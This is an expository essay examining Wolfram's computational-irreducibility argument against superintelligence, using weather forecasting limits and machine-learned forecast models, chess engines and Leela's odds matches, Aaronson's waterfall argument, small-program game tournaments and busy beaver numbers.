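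Wolfram had already allowed for what he called "superficial reducibility". Israeli and Goldenfeld note that nobody has clearly distinguished it from real reducibility.

### Why small errors matter so much

Unlike with Rule 110, nobody knows the atmosphere's starting state exactly. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until the prediction is useless, even though the system follows fixed laws. *The Structure of Opacity* gives an extreme example from the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to make the molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions.

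Chaos and irreducibility limit prediction in different ways. One chaotic process doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. It has a shortcut, since a formula gives the thousandth result directly. But each doubling uses up one binary digit of the starting number, so someone who knows only the first fifty digits cannot predict anything about the result after fifty steps. Rule 110 has no general shortcut, even for someone who knows the starting row perfectly.

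If errors double every *d* days, an initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some limit *E*, it stays useful for *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Making the initial error ten times smaller extends this by *d* × log₂10 days, or about 3.3 doubling times, regardless of how large the initial error was.

| Errors double every | Gain from measuring ten times better | Improvement needed for ten more days |
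|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3 days | about 1,000 times |
| 2 days | 6.6 days | 32 times |
| 5 days | 16.6 days | 4 times |

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts, usually attributed to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled in five days in an early model of the atmosphere, and extrapolated the limit from that. In recent models, the doubling time is closer to one day.

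Lorenz's 1969 argument was more pessimistic than the table. He proposed that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones and spread upwards, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added three days, and each later one added half as much as the one before, even endless improvements would add only six days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. Unlike ordinary chaos, it sets a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

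Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model was a poor guide to that limit because it left out important processes. Vonich and Hakim collect newer estimates. One is about 15 days for the middle latitudes if initial errors shrink tenfold. Another is 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

This limit comes from missing information about the present, so a forecaster with unlimited computing power would still face it. It has little to do with computational irreducibility, and Wolfram also separates the two. He grants that the paths of three bodies attracting one another by gravity depend sensitively on where the bodies start, but says the main difficulty is the intrinsic complexity of the paths.

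### Forecasting by machine learning

A conventional forecasting model uses physical equations to calculate the motion of the air on a grid, and approximate formulas for anything too small for the grid to resolve. Even the model behind ERA5, the standard reconstruction of past weather, has a resolution of about 31 kilometres, so it averages away a great deal of detail from the start.

Machine-learned models mostly don't use the equations. A neural network is trained on about forty years of ERA5 data to predict the state of the atmosphere about 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill while using orders of magnitude less computation.

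Leading forecasting centres are now putting these models into operation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces ERA5, has one called AIFS. Google DeepMind's models include GraphCast, which gives a single forecast, and GenCast, which gives a range of possible forecasts. The models still have serious weaknesses. They forecast extremes poorly when their training data contains no precedent, and they get the statistics of small-scale features wrong. They also depend on a physics-based model for their training data.

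Their success is still surprising, because one earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a cruder method, which searches the past for the day most like today, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the main reason for the success is how much the training data leave out.

The test used the Lorenz 96 system, a simple mathematical stand-in for the atmosphere with 8 slow variables for the large-scale circulation and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. Some networks received only the slow variables, at long intervals, while others received all the variables at every step. The networks with complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. They had learned the true system, including the fast processes through which errors grow. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in the networks with the least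 data.

A similar pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model that comes in versions with different time steps. A forecast is usually considered skillful if its departures from normal conditions correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or better. The version with 24-hour steps stayed above that level for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one in the Lorenz system, because the one-hour version also reuses its own imperfect output 24 times as often.

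The coarse models can even run backwards. A network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained in reverse "predicted" earlier weather with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. Physical equations fail badly when run this way, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow explosively. The network has evidently learned a smoother system that resembles the atmosphere at large scales, rather than retracing what the atmosphere did step by step.

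This is close to what Israeli and Goldenfeld did with cellular automata, except that a network's large-scale rule is approximate and the network learns it from examples, so nobody has to choose a projection and check every case.

### Testing the two-week limit again

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test whether any starting state would give a good forecast beyond two weeks. Their method requires knowing what the weather turned out to be. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer and longer periods.

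They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The adjusted starting states reduced the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. They extended the method to 32 days for 61 of the dates. Those hindcasts (forecasts of weather that has already happened) stayed above the 0.6 level for 27.5 days, and some statistically detectable skill remained at 33 days. The adjustments were on average no larger than the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

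Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in large-scale features may matter most, and that the butterfly effect may reach the large scales only weakly. If so, the limit of weather prediction could be a month or more. But their evidence could also reflect GraphCast's limitations. GraphCast does not reproduce the butterfly effect, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute to coarse training data, not to the atmosphere. Some of the adjustments to the starting states also correct for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

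Precision is another problem, because longer periods required finer adjustments. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days because going further brought little benefit. They needed 64-bit numbers for the 32-day runs. No weather station measures anything to seven digits. The experiment shows that starting states exist from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month, but nobody yet knows how to find one before the month is over.

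### What Wolfram's "no" establishes

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram answers "inevitably and firmly no", because he takes solving science to mean being able to work out everything, which computational irreducibility prevents. He expects AI to be useful where a roughly right answer is enough, and to fail where the details matter and there is no pocket of reducibility.

Wolfram backs this up with small experiments. In one, a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) was trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour and then had to continue new ones. It did well on the simple parts of the pattern but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. In another, a network had to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity directly from their starting positions and velocities. It again managed only the simpler cases, which Wolfram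 takes as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible.

That evidence is weak, because a network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists, and these networks were small. Even the reduced version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used has 36.7 million parameters. Wolfram mentions that the first network's errors sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and that he can't be sure they wouldn't do so again. The general argument from universality is much stronger, but it concerns a predictor that must succeed in every case.

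Wolfram writes that neural networks may be able to predict some aspects of the weather quite well, but that if "will it rain tomorrow?" is not among them, there will be no choice but to compute the answer explicitly, perhaps at impractical length. The record of AI forecasting suggests that much of what people want to know can be predicted without that explicit computation, at least for large-scale weather over the next week or so.

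Computational irreducibility limits what any predictor can do, humans and superintelligences included, but predictors can differ enormously within that limit. Wolfram Science describes how people forecast the weather for themselves by looking at the sky and remembering what followed last time. Weather maps of large areas, available since the mid-1800s, gave forecasters much more information, and computer models came later. If Wolfram is right, a person looking at the sky and a supercomputer at a forecasting centre are computationally equivalent, but the supercomputer is still a much better guide for planning a voyage.

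Wolfram's essay suggests how such differences arise. He thinks that in protein folding, neural networks have probably "somehow found pockets of reducibility that we didn't know were there". A system that finds more pockets will predict more, and he has since applied a similar idea to larger brains. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that a superintelligence could not create a shortcut where none exists, but it could extend the range of forecasts, give better probabilities, and find plans that work across many possible futures.

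The weather offers some support for Wolfram's doubts about superintelligence. If large-scale forecasts can reach no further than two weeks and the best models already reach nine or ten days, a superintelligence could extend what people now achieve with computers by only about five days. But this limit comes mainly from chaos and imperfect measurement, which would constrain a superintelligence in the same way if the Principle of Computational Equivalence were false.

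## Chess: equal in principle, far apart in play

Both players in a chess game see the whole board and know all the rules, whereas weather forecasters have to work from imperfect measurements. If one chess player keeps beating the other, it is because that player works out better moves in the time allowed. This makes chess a good test of how much two computationally equivalent players can differ in skill.

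A chess program, or engine, is a list of instructions. A typical engine lists the legal moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on for as far ahead as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works back to the move with the best guaranteed result, assuming that each side always picks what is best for itself. Modern engines do the scoring with a neural network, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Following these instructions takes no talent for chess, so a beginner with a pencil, enough paper and no deadline could carry them out by rote and arrive at the engine's moves. The beginner and the engine are therefore equal in computational sophistication.

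The lack of a deadline matters a great deal. According to the Stockfish team, version 18 of their engine can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. At one position a minute, without stopping, the beginner would need about 950 years to reproduce one second of that search, and nobody could do the neural network's arithmetic for a position that quickly.

### What a rating measures

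Chess players measure performance with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If *D* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula for the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the stronger player should score 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can hope for about one point in a hundred games, say two draws and ninety-eight losses. A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player 0.91, and a gap of 200 gives 0.76. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain rating points, and players who score less lose them.

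The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so no prediction would change if everyone's rating rose by 1,000. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who play each other.

Magnus Carlsen leads the human list for December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. Under the formula, a 12-point lead gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.517 against either of them, so the three are practically level.

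Chess engines have their own rating lists, which volunteers compile by running the programs against each other. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another. Both lists use shuffled starting positions, but each has its own variant of the game, its own opponents and its own arbitrary zero point, so the same program's ratings can differ by 264 points on the same day.

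The top engines and the top humans don't play rated games against each other, so there is no sound basis for predicting Carlsen's results against an engine from the difference in their ratings. Subtracting his 2804 from 3829 would imply one draw in about 180 games, and subtracting it from 4093 would imply one in more than 800.

A better comparison handicaps the engine until the two sides are level. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would play about as well as the human champion if it had a thousandth of his time, or about seven seconds to his two hours. Nobody seems to have played that match, but strong players have played many games against an engine that starts with less material.

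### Playing without a knight

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, following the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its odds versions begin the game without a knight, a rook or the queen. A knight is worth three pawns by the usual textbook values, a rook five and a queen nine. An extra knight at the start would normally decide a game between two grandmasters.

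| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3 out of 10 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15 out of 18 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9½ out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3½ out of 8 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22 out of 31 |
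| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14 out of 34 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) points out that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Liang was rated 2687, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, and no higher-rated player was known to have taken knight odds from an engine. Yet Navara won easily, with Leela scoring 30 per cent over ten games, while Liang lost easily, with Leela scoring 68 per cent over fourteen. Under the Elo formula, that difference is worth roughly 280 points, although the matches were too short to give a precise figure.

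The developers credit a new network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that they trained it further on knight-odds games between the older Leela and an engine that imitates strong human play. It also reports the unofficial match with Lenderman. Before that match, the best result by an engine at knight odds and a similar pace was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches with grandmasters. The extra training changed only the numbers in Leela's network, so Leela remained the same kind of program, with no greater computational sophistication.

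Humans do much better with more time. Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473, more than 200 points below Liang, but he had an hour per game and won 4½–3½. The Vietnamese VnExpress report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes how he won the first two games by keeping the position closed and the pawns symmetrical, a structure that engines have long handled badly. He miscalculated and lost the fifth game, then played safely for draws.

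The same pattern holds at rook odds. For the games in the November 2025 row, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates a performance rating of 2321 for Leela. Under the Elo formula, its score of 22 points out of 31 corresponds to a lead of 155 points over its opponents' average rating of 2166. Against players from the world's top fifty in blitz, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses without its rook, a performance rating of 2909. The difference of about 600 points measures how much better people play, relative to Leela, when they have more time to think.

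Nakamura, one of the three best players in the world, had less time. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and another 9½–4½ at rook odds. He drew a match at queen odds at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, later offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over thirty blitz games when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman allowed a little more time. Players then played more than 400 games at the slower pace before Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14. The only other player to come close lost 25–32.

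Leela Chess Zero's developers estimate, from small samples, that in slow games a human rated about 2600 would break even against the engine at knight odds, and one rated about 2400 at rook odds. The players in Jerusalem were young and probably stronger than their ratings. Leela was playing at blitz speed, in up to a dozen games at once on one graphics card, so the figures may understate what an engine could do.

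A player who starts a game without one rook will lose against correct play. Leela wins such games by keeping them complicated until the opponent makes a mistake. The website that hosted the Jerusalem games scores each player's accuracy by checking their moves against Stockfish's analysis. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The odds therefore measure the difference between Leela and its human opponents, not the difference between Leela and a perfect player.

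### How much better could anyone play?

Noughts and crosses has no headroom above good human play, because the game is so small: the board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Chess is finite too, so in principle a computer could solve it completely, and for small numbers of pieces computers have done so. An endgame table covers every position with a given set of pieces. The program that builds it starts from checkmates and works backwards:

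1. Mark every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions still unmarked are draws.

Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. An engine that consults them plays those endings perfectly, while grandmasters still make mistakes in them. The full game begins with 32 pieces and has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody will ever build the whole table, but the beginner could with unlimited time and paper. The beginner is therefore as computationally sophisticated as both Stockfish and a perfect player, although a perfect player might well beat Stockfish.

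Nobody knows how far today's engines are from perfect play, but they are still improving decades after they overtook the best humans. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17. The Stockfish team reports a further gain of up to 44 points for version 19, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.56 against version 18. Top engines also still differ in their evaluations of who is winning. The Spectator Australia describes a position that Stockfish rated as an almost certain win for White, although Leela had found a resource that made the outcome much less clear.

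Better play doesn't always bring better results, however. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play on both sides. If so, even a perfect player could only draw with an opponent who made no decisive mistake. Engines already beat humans so regularly from the normal starting position that another hundred Elo points would hardly change the score. Such gains show up again in odds games, where the engine starts with a handicap and has room to improve its score. These games also show the limits of superior skill: with enough time to think, a player far below Carlsen's level can hold the strongest engines to an even score when the engine starts without a rook. Few tasks allow such exact comparisons, and the evidence on room for improvement in persuasion or forecasting is less precise.

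### The waterfall that plays chess

If a beginner who follows Stockfish's instructions is computing chess moves, perhaps a waterfall is too. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle both used versions of this argument against computationalism, the view that the mind is literally a computer. If even a waterfall computes whatever we like, computing can hardly be what makes something a mind. Wolfram also counts flowing water as the brain's equal, but Putnam and Searle were not arguing for that view.

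Aaronson (2011) sets out the reasoning in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The laws of physics take a waterfall from an initial state to a final state. If the laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be *n* different initial states, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ the final states they lead to. Any program that rearranges the numbers from 1 to *n* turns each number *i* into some number σ(*i*). If we label each *s*ᵢ with *i* and each *t*ᵢ with σ(*i*), the waterfall also turns each *i* into σ(*i*), so it "runs" the program.

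Suppose there are only three chess positions, and a program answers them with moves 3, 1 and 2. Label three states of the water 1, 2 and 3, and label the states that follow them 3, 1 and 2. Under these labels, the waterfall gives the same three moves as the program. With different labels, the same water would count as factoring numbers or simulating another waterfall. Searle concluded that by any objective test "any thermostat, pocket calculator, or waterfall" behaves intelligently, and that this sense of intelligent behaviour has no psychological relevance.

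David Chalmers answered with a parody, which Aaronson mentions. By the same logic, no cake recipe can give rise to crumbliness, because a recipe is only a string of symbols. Yet a cake baked from the recipe does crumble. Likewise, a program on paper may lack properties that a physical system has when it runs the program. This is a good reply to the argument that running a program cannot produce a mind because programs are mere symbols, but it leaves open whether the waterfall is running the chess program.

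Aaronson approaches that question by imagining someone who wants to use the waterfall in a game. This person needs an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another for reading a good move off the final state. In the example with three positions, whoever wrote the labels 3, 1 and 2 already knew the moves. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that in real chess, too, any such translation would solve the chess problem itself and make no essential use of the water. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall. If he is right, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, regardless of who is looking at it.

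He has not proved the conjecture, and he concedes that being certain would require knowing the physics of waterfalls in detail. But the conjecture is very plausible, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts it when discussing whether machines could make moral judgements.

Aaronson allows only "reasonable" ways of encoding the water's states, and a critic might say that this assumes what he wants to prove. He replies that every computational problem includes a choice about how to write down its input and output. For example, splitting a large number into its prime factors is hard if the number is written in ordinary digits, but trivial if it is written as a list of its prime factors.

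Complexity theorists, who study the time and memory that problems require, faced the same difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They count a problem as hardest if every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a program with very limited resources, often a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that is a small multiple of twenty bits. A program limited only to polynomial time could solve the original problem itself, without relying on the one it translates into, so every problem in the class would count as hardest.

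Aaronson concludes that calling chess-playing and waterfall simulation equivalent is meaningful only if a translator too weak to do either task can convert one into the other. Rule 110 meets this standard, because Neary and Woods had to use such a weak translator to prove that predicting it is as hard as any polynomial-time problem. The beginner also meets it, because copying down a position and reading off a move take no skill, and the beginner works out the move by following the instructions.

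### From "computes" to "is intelligent"

The waterfall example raises a problem for the second step of Wolfram's argument, which identifies intelligence with computational sophistication. If any labelling counts, every sufficiently large object computes everything, so computing chess moves is no reason to call something intelligent. If only easy translations count, anyone who calls a natural system the equal of a brain has to show that an easy translation exists, which nobody has done for a waterfall or a storm.

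A defender of the principle can fairly reply that Wolfram never relied on assigning labels freely to physical states. He claims that turbulent water is universal through its own dynamics, as Rule 110 is. If so, the water would carry out the steps of a chess program given the right starting state, and translating the result would take little computation. Requiring an easy translation settles only which system is doing the computing, so one can accept that requirement and still disregard how long the universal system takes. Aaronson's answer therefore rebuts Searle's waterfall argument without refuting Wolfram's principle.

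The two views would conflict if a waterfall were efficient as well as universal. A chess program could then use the water for most of its search and do less computation itself, contrary to Aaronson's conjecture. Both views could be right if the waterfall were universal but far too slow to help. Nobody can set a waterfall's state precisely enough to test which is the case.

This defence does not support the last step of the argument, that equality leaves little room for a vastly superior intellect. The equality between the beginner and Stockfish is as secure as any in the subject, since it involves no strange encoding or conjecture about physics, yet the beginner still loses every game. Aaronson observes that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the question is which are feasible. He grants that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds may be a matter for engineers,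 but thinks that a gap as large as the one between reading a book and reading every possible book is a difference in kind.

The defender might say that this gap is only one of speed and would close if people had enough time. The odds matches partly support this, since Leela's opponents did better in slower games. But speed explains only some of Leela's strength. Against Benjamin, Leela searched 20,000 positions per move, while Stockfish can search 25,000 times as many in one second on the best hardware. Leela also gained most from retraining its network, which improved its evaluation of positions.

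A more promising defence is that chess is a special case. It has simple rules and many regularities that a well-trained network can exploit, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Where a process has none, even a superior intelligence would have to run it step by step. That may well be true, but the limit would then come from the task and have little to do with the computational equality of the minds attempting it.

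## Small programs in competition: do larger ones win?

Chess may be a special case, since people have spent decades building programs for it. Wolfram avoided this problem in an experiment he reported in *Games between Programs* in June 2026. He took two very simple games and had every small program of a given type play every other, instead of designing good players.

In the first game, matching pennies, both players show heads or tails at the same time in each round. If the coins match, player 1 gains a point and player 2 loses one. If they differ, player 2 gains a point and player 1 loses one. As Wolfram observes in *Game theory*, a note to *A New Kind of Science*, a program that can predict its opponent's every move always wins.

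### A strategy with three states

Most of Wolfram's players are finite state machines. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman defines such a machine as a finite set of states, including a starting state. The current state determines the machine's move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. The machine's size is its number of states. Its current state is its only memory of earlier moves, so a three-state machine can distinguish at most three kinds of history.

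Here is a three-state machine for player 1, who wants the coins to match:

| State | Plays | Next state if the opponent plays heads | Next state if the opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Heads | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Heads | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Tails | 1 | 2 |

Suppose its opponent has two states and simply alternates between heads and tails:

| Round | State | Machine plays | Opponent plays | Machine's points |
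|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 6 | 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 |

After one mistake, the machine matches its opponent in every round. It also beats an opponent that always plays heads, because it then never leaves state 1. No two-state machine can settle into winning every round against both opponents. It would need one state for heads and one for tails to match the alternating opponent. After seeing heads, it would then have to leave the heads state against that opponent but stay in it against the steady one.

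### What extra states are worth

There are 64 possible tables of this kind with two states and 5,832 with three, but many behave identically, so Wolfram counts 22 distinct two-state machines and 956 distinct three-state ones. He averages each machine's points per round over all its opponents, so a score of 1 means that in the long run the machine wins every round against every opponent.

When the two-state machines play one another, the best averages about 0.151. The best three-state machine averages 0.593 against the same opponents, mostly by eventually matching their moves. The best four-state machine reaches the maximum score against 16 of the 22 opponents.

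With ten states there are about 10²³ possible tables, far too many to try. Wolfram instead started with one machine and made random changes to its moves and its links between states, keeping each change unless it lowered the average score. The resulting machine reaches the maximum score against every two-state opponent, using different groups of its states for different opponents. Against the 956 three-state machines, which were not used to select it, it still averages 0.603.

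Larger machines can do much better, but these figures describe only the best machine of each size. The best of 956 machines would tend to beat the best of 22 even if size gave no advantage, and Wolfram acknowledges that scores vary more among three-state machines partly because there are more of them.

The average machine gains nothing from an extra state. We can turn any game between a three-state machine and a two-state machine into another by swapping heads and tails in everything the larger machine plays, and swapping the smaller machine's reactions to heads and tails. The smaller machine then makes the same moves and the larger one makes the opposite moves, so every match becomes a mismatch. Over all possible tables, the wins and losses therefore cancel exactly. An extra state makes better play possible, but someone still has to find the machine that uses it well.

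The number of states needed to beat every opponent of a given size also grows quickly with that size. A machine with *k* states can repeat any list of *k* moves, and there are 2ᵏ such lists. To predict all of them, a player must be in a different state for each list when a repetition begins. If two lists shared a state, the player would make the same prediction at the first place where they differ, and would be wrong about one of them. The player therefore needs at least 2ᵏ states, which is 4 against two-state machines, 1,024 against ten-state machines and more than 10³⁰ against hundred-state machines.

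Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that this is also roughly the size at which a machine starts to do as well as if it knew its opponent's moves in advance. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that with a smaller lead in size, such as the cube of the other machine's number of states, the larger machine's advantage shrinks to zero as both machines grow, if both sides play as well as possible. Playing as well as possible includes choosing one's machine at random, so that the opponent can't prepare for it. Wolfram's large machines did well partly because they faced a fixed list of small machines, most of which weren't chosen for skill.

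### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Unlike in matching pennies, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Wolfram's scores for this game are negative even for the winners, so a score closer to zero is better.

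| States of the player | States of the opponents | Best average, matching pennies | Best average, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.151 | −0.866 |
| 2 | 3 | – | −0.97 |
| 3 | 3 | – | −0.885 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.593 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | at least 0.62 | −0.77 |
| 10 (evolved) | 2 | 1 | −0.73 |
| 10 (evolved) | 3 | 0.603 | – |

Larger machines again do better against two-state opponents, but here the gains are small. Going from two states to three adds about 0.07, and going from four to ten adds only 0.04.

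The winner among the two-state machines is grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then always defects. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, ranks far down the list. Tit-for-tat is famous because it did best in a tournament of programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1979. Wolfram was always suspicious of that result because the tournament included only the programs people happened to submit.

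Wolfram's own rankings also depend on how the games are run and scored. Grim trigger takes the lead only after 13 rounds. In matching pennies, one three-state machine has the highest mean score and another has the highest median. Wolfram also counts every distinct opponent equally. A weighted average over all environments, like the one used in the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, could produce a different winner.

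### Winning without complicated behaviour

Among the three-state machines, Wolfram found no strong correlation between a machine's score and the complexity of its behaviour. He measured complexity by compressing the record of each machine's games with a standard program, since complicated records compress less. One might have expected the winners to behave in complicated ways, especially if intelligence is computational sophistication.

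Cellular automata gave a clearer result, and complexity did not help. To turn an automaton into a player, Wolfram used the opponent's past moves as the starting row, ran the rule for as many steps as there had been moves, and took the next move from the final cell. He tested all 19,683 three-colour rules of a simple type against the 16 two-colour ones. The highest-scoring rules tended to behave simply, while the most complicated ones averaged close to zero. In his 2002 book, a note also called *Games between programs* describes the same pattern among the 256 elementary rules.

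Larger programs don't always do better. Wolfram also used tiny Turing machines as players, with the opponent's moves written on the tape. The best of the 16 one-state machines averages about 0.81 against the others, and the best of the 4,096 two-state machines also gets 0.81 against those same opponents. Against two-state finite state machines, the best two-state Turing machine averages 0.4 and a three-state finite state machine averages 0.593, even though a Turing machine can reread the whole history of the game.

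These results don't refute the Principle of Computational Equivalence, because it doesn't cover finite state machines, which are not universal and whose games against each other eventually repeat. Machines of different sizes also aren't computational equals, since a larger one can do computations that a smaller one can't. Chess remains the better test of how far computational equals can differ in performance. The experiment may still be relevant to real minds, because any computer with finite memory is, strictly speaking, a finite state machine with an enormous number of states, and a brain probably is too.

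Wolfram concludes that one usually has to run a competition to find out which program wins, which he regards as a typical result of computational irreducibility. He expects larger programs to behave mostly the same way, but allows that they may contain new pockets of reducibility that lead to success. He draws no conclusion about superintelligence from these games.

### The argument against an "apex intelligence"

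Three years earlier, in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) used an argument about competition to answer the fear that AIs could improve themselves until a single "apex intelligence" dominated everything else. He replied that computational irreducibility means no system can be "best at everything". Some other system will exceed any achievement one specifies, so he expects many AIs in balance, with no single winner.

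He calls this a core result of metabiology, a field that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin founded to find a mathematical proof of Darwinian evolution. In Chaitin's model, organisms and mutations are both programs. A mutation takes the current organism as input and produces a new one, which survives if it is fitter. According to *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017), the model approaches its target in roughly quadratic time, whereas uniformly random changes would take exponential time.

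Progress in this model is endless because of how Chaitin chose to measure fitness. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) explains that he chose measures that evolution can never exhaust. One of them is the busy beaver function, which is also the basis of Wolfram's own example, in which, for any limit on running time, some Turing machine runs longer and still halts.

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game in 1962. One starts every two-symbol Turing machine with *n* states on a blank tape, ignores those that never halt, and finds the longest run among the rest. That number of steps is S(*n*). For two states, the following machine holds the record:

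- In state A, it prints 1 on a blank square, moves right and enters B. On a 1, it moves left and enters B.
- In state B, it prints 1 on a blank square, moves left and enters A. On a 1, it moves right and halts.

With 0 for a blank square and brackets around the head's position, the whole run looks like this:

```
Start    0  0 [0] 0    A
Step 1   0  0  1 [0]   B
Step 2   0  0 [1] 1    A
Step 3   0 [0] 1  1    B
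Step 4  [0] 1  1  1    A
Step 5   1 [1] 1  1    B
Step 6   1  1 [1] 1    halt
```

So S(2) is 6. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues give the later values and prove the five-state value in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025).

| States | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 steps |
| 3 | 21 steps |
| 4 | 107 steps |
| 5 | 47,176,870 steps |
| 6 | Unknown, but more than 2↑↑↑5 steps |

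The number in the last row is a tower of powers (2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on) whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos. No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, anyone could find out whether a machine ever halts by running it for S(*n*) steps and checking whether it was still going.

Wolfram is right that there is no longest run overall, but there is a longest run for each machine size. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs longest before halting in 1989, and a collaboration of mostly amateur researchers finished the proof in 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. Anything people can build is limited in size, and under such a limit Wolfram's argument does not rule out a single best system for a given task.

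The numbers are also evidence against the idea that there is little room for systems more capable than humans. The four-state champion stops after 107 steps, and adding one state allows a run about 440,000 times as long. If some system exceeds any achievement one can specify, then some system exceeds even a million times the best that humans have done. Wolfram's 2023 argument is therefore hard to reconcile with his 2016 remark that superintelligence is less plausible. The argument implies that there are systems far beyond any given one, although it doesn't show that anyone could find or build them.

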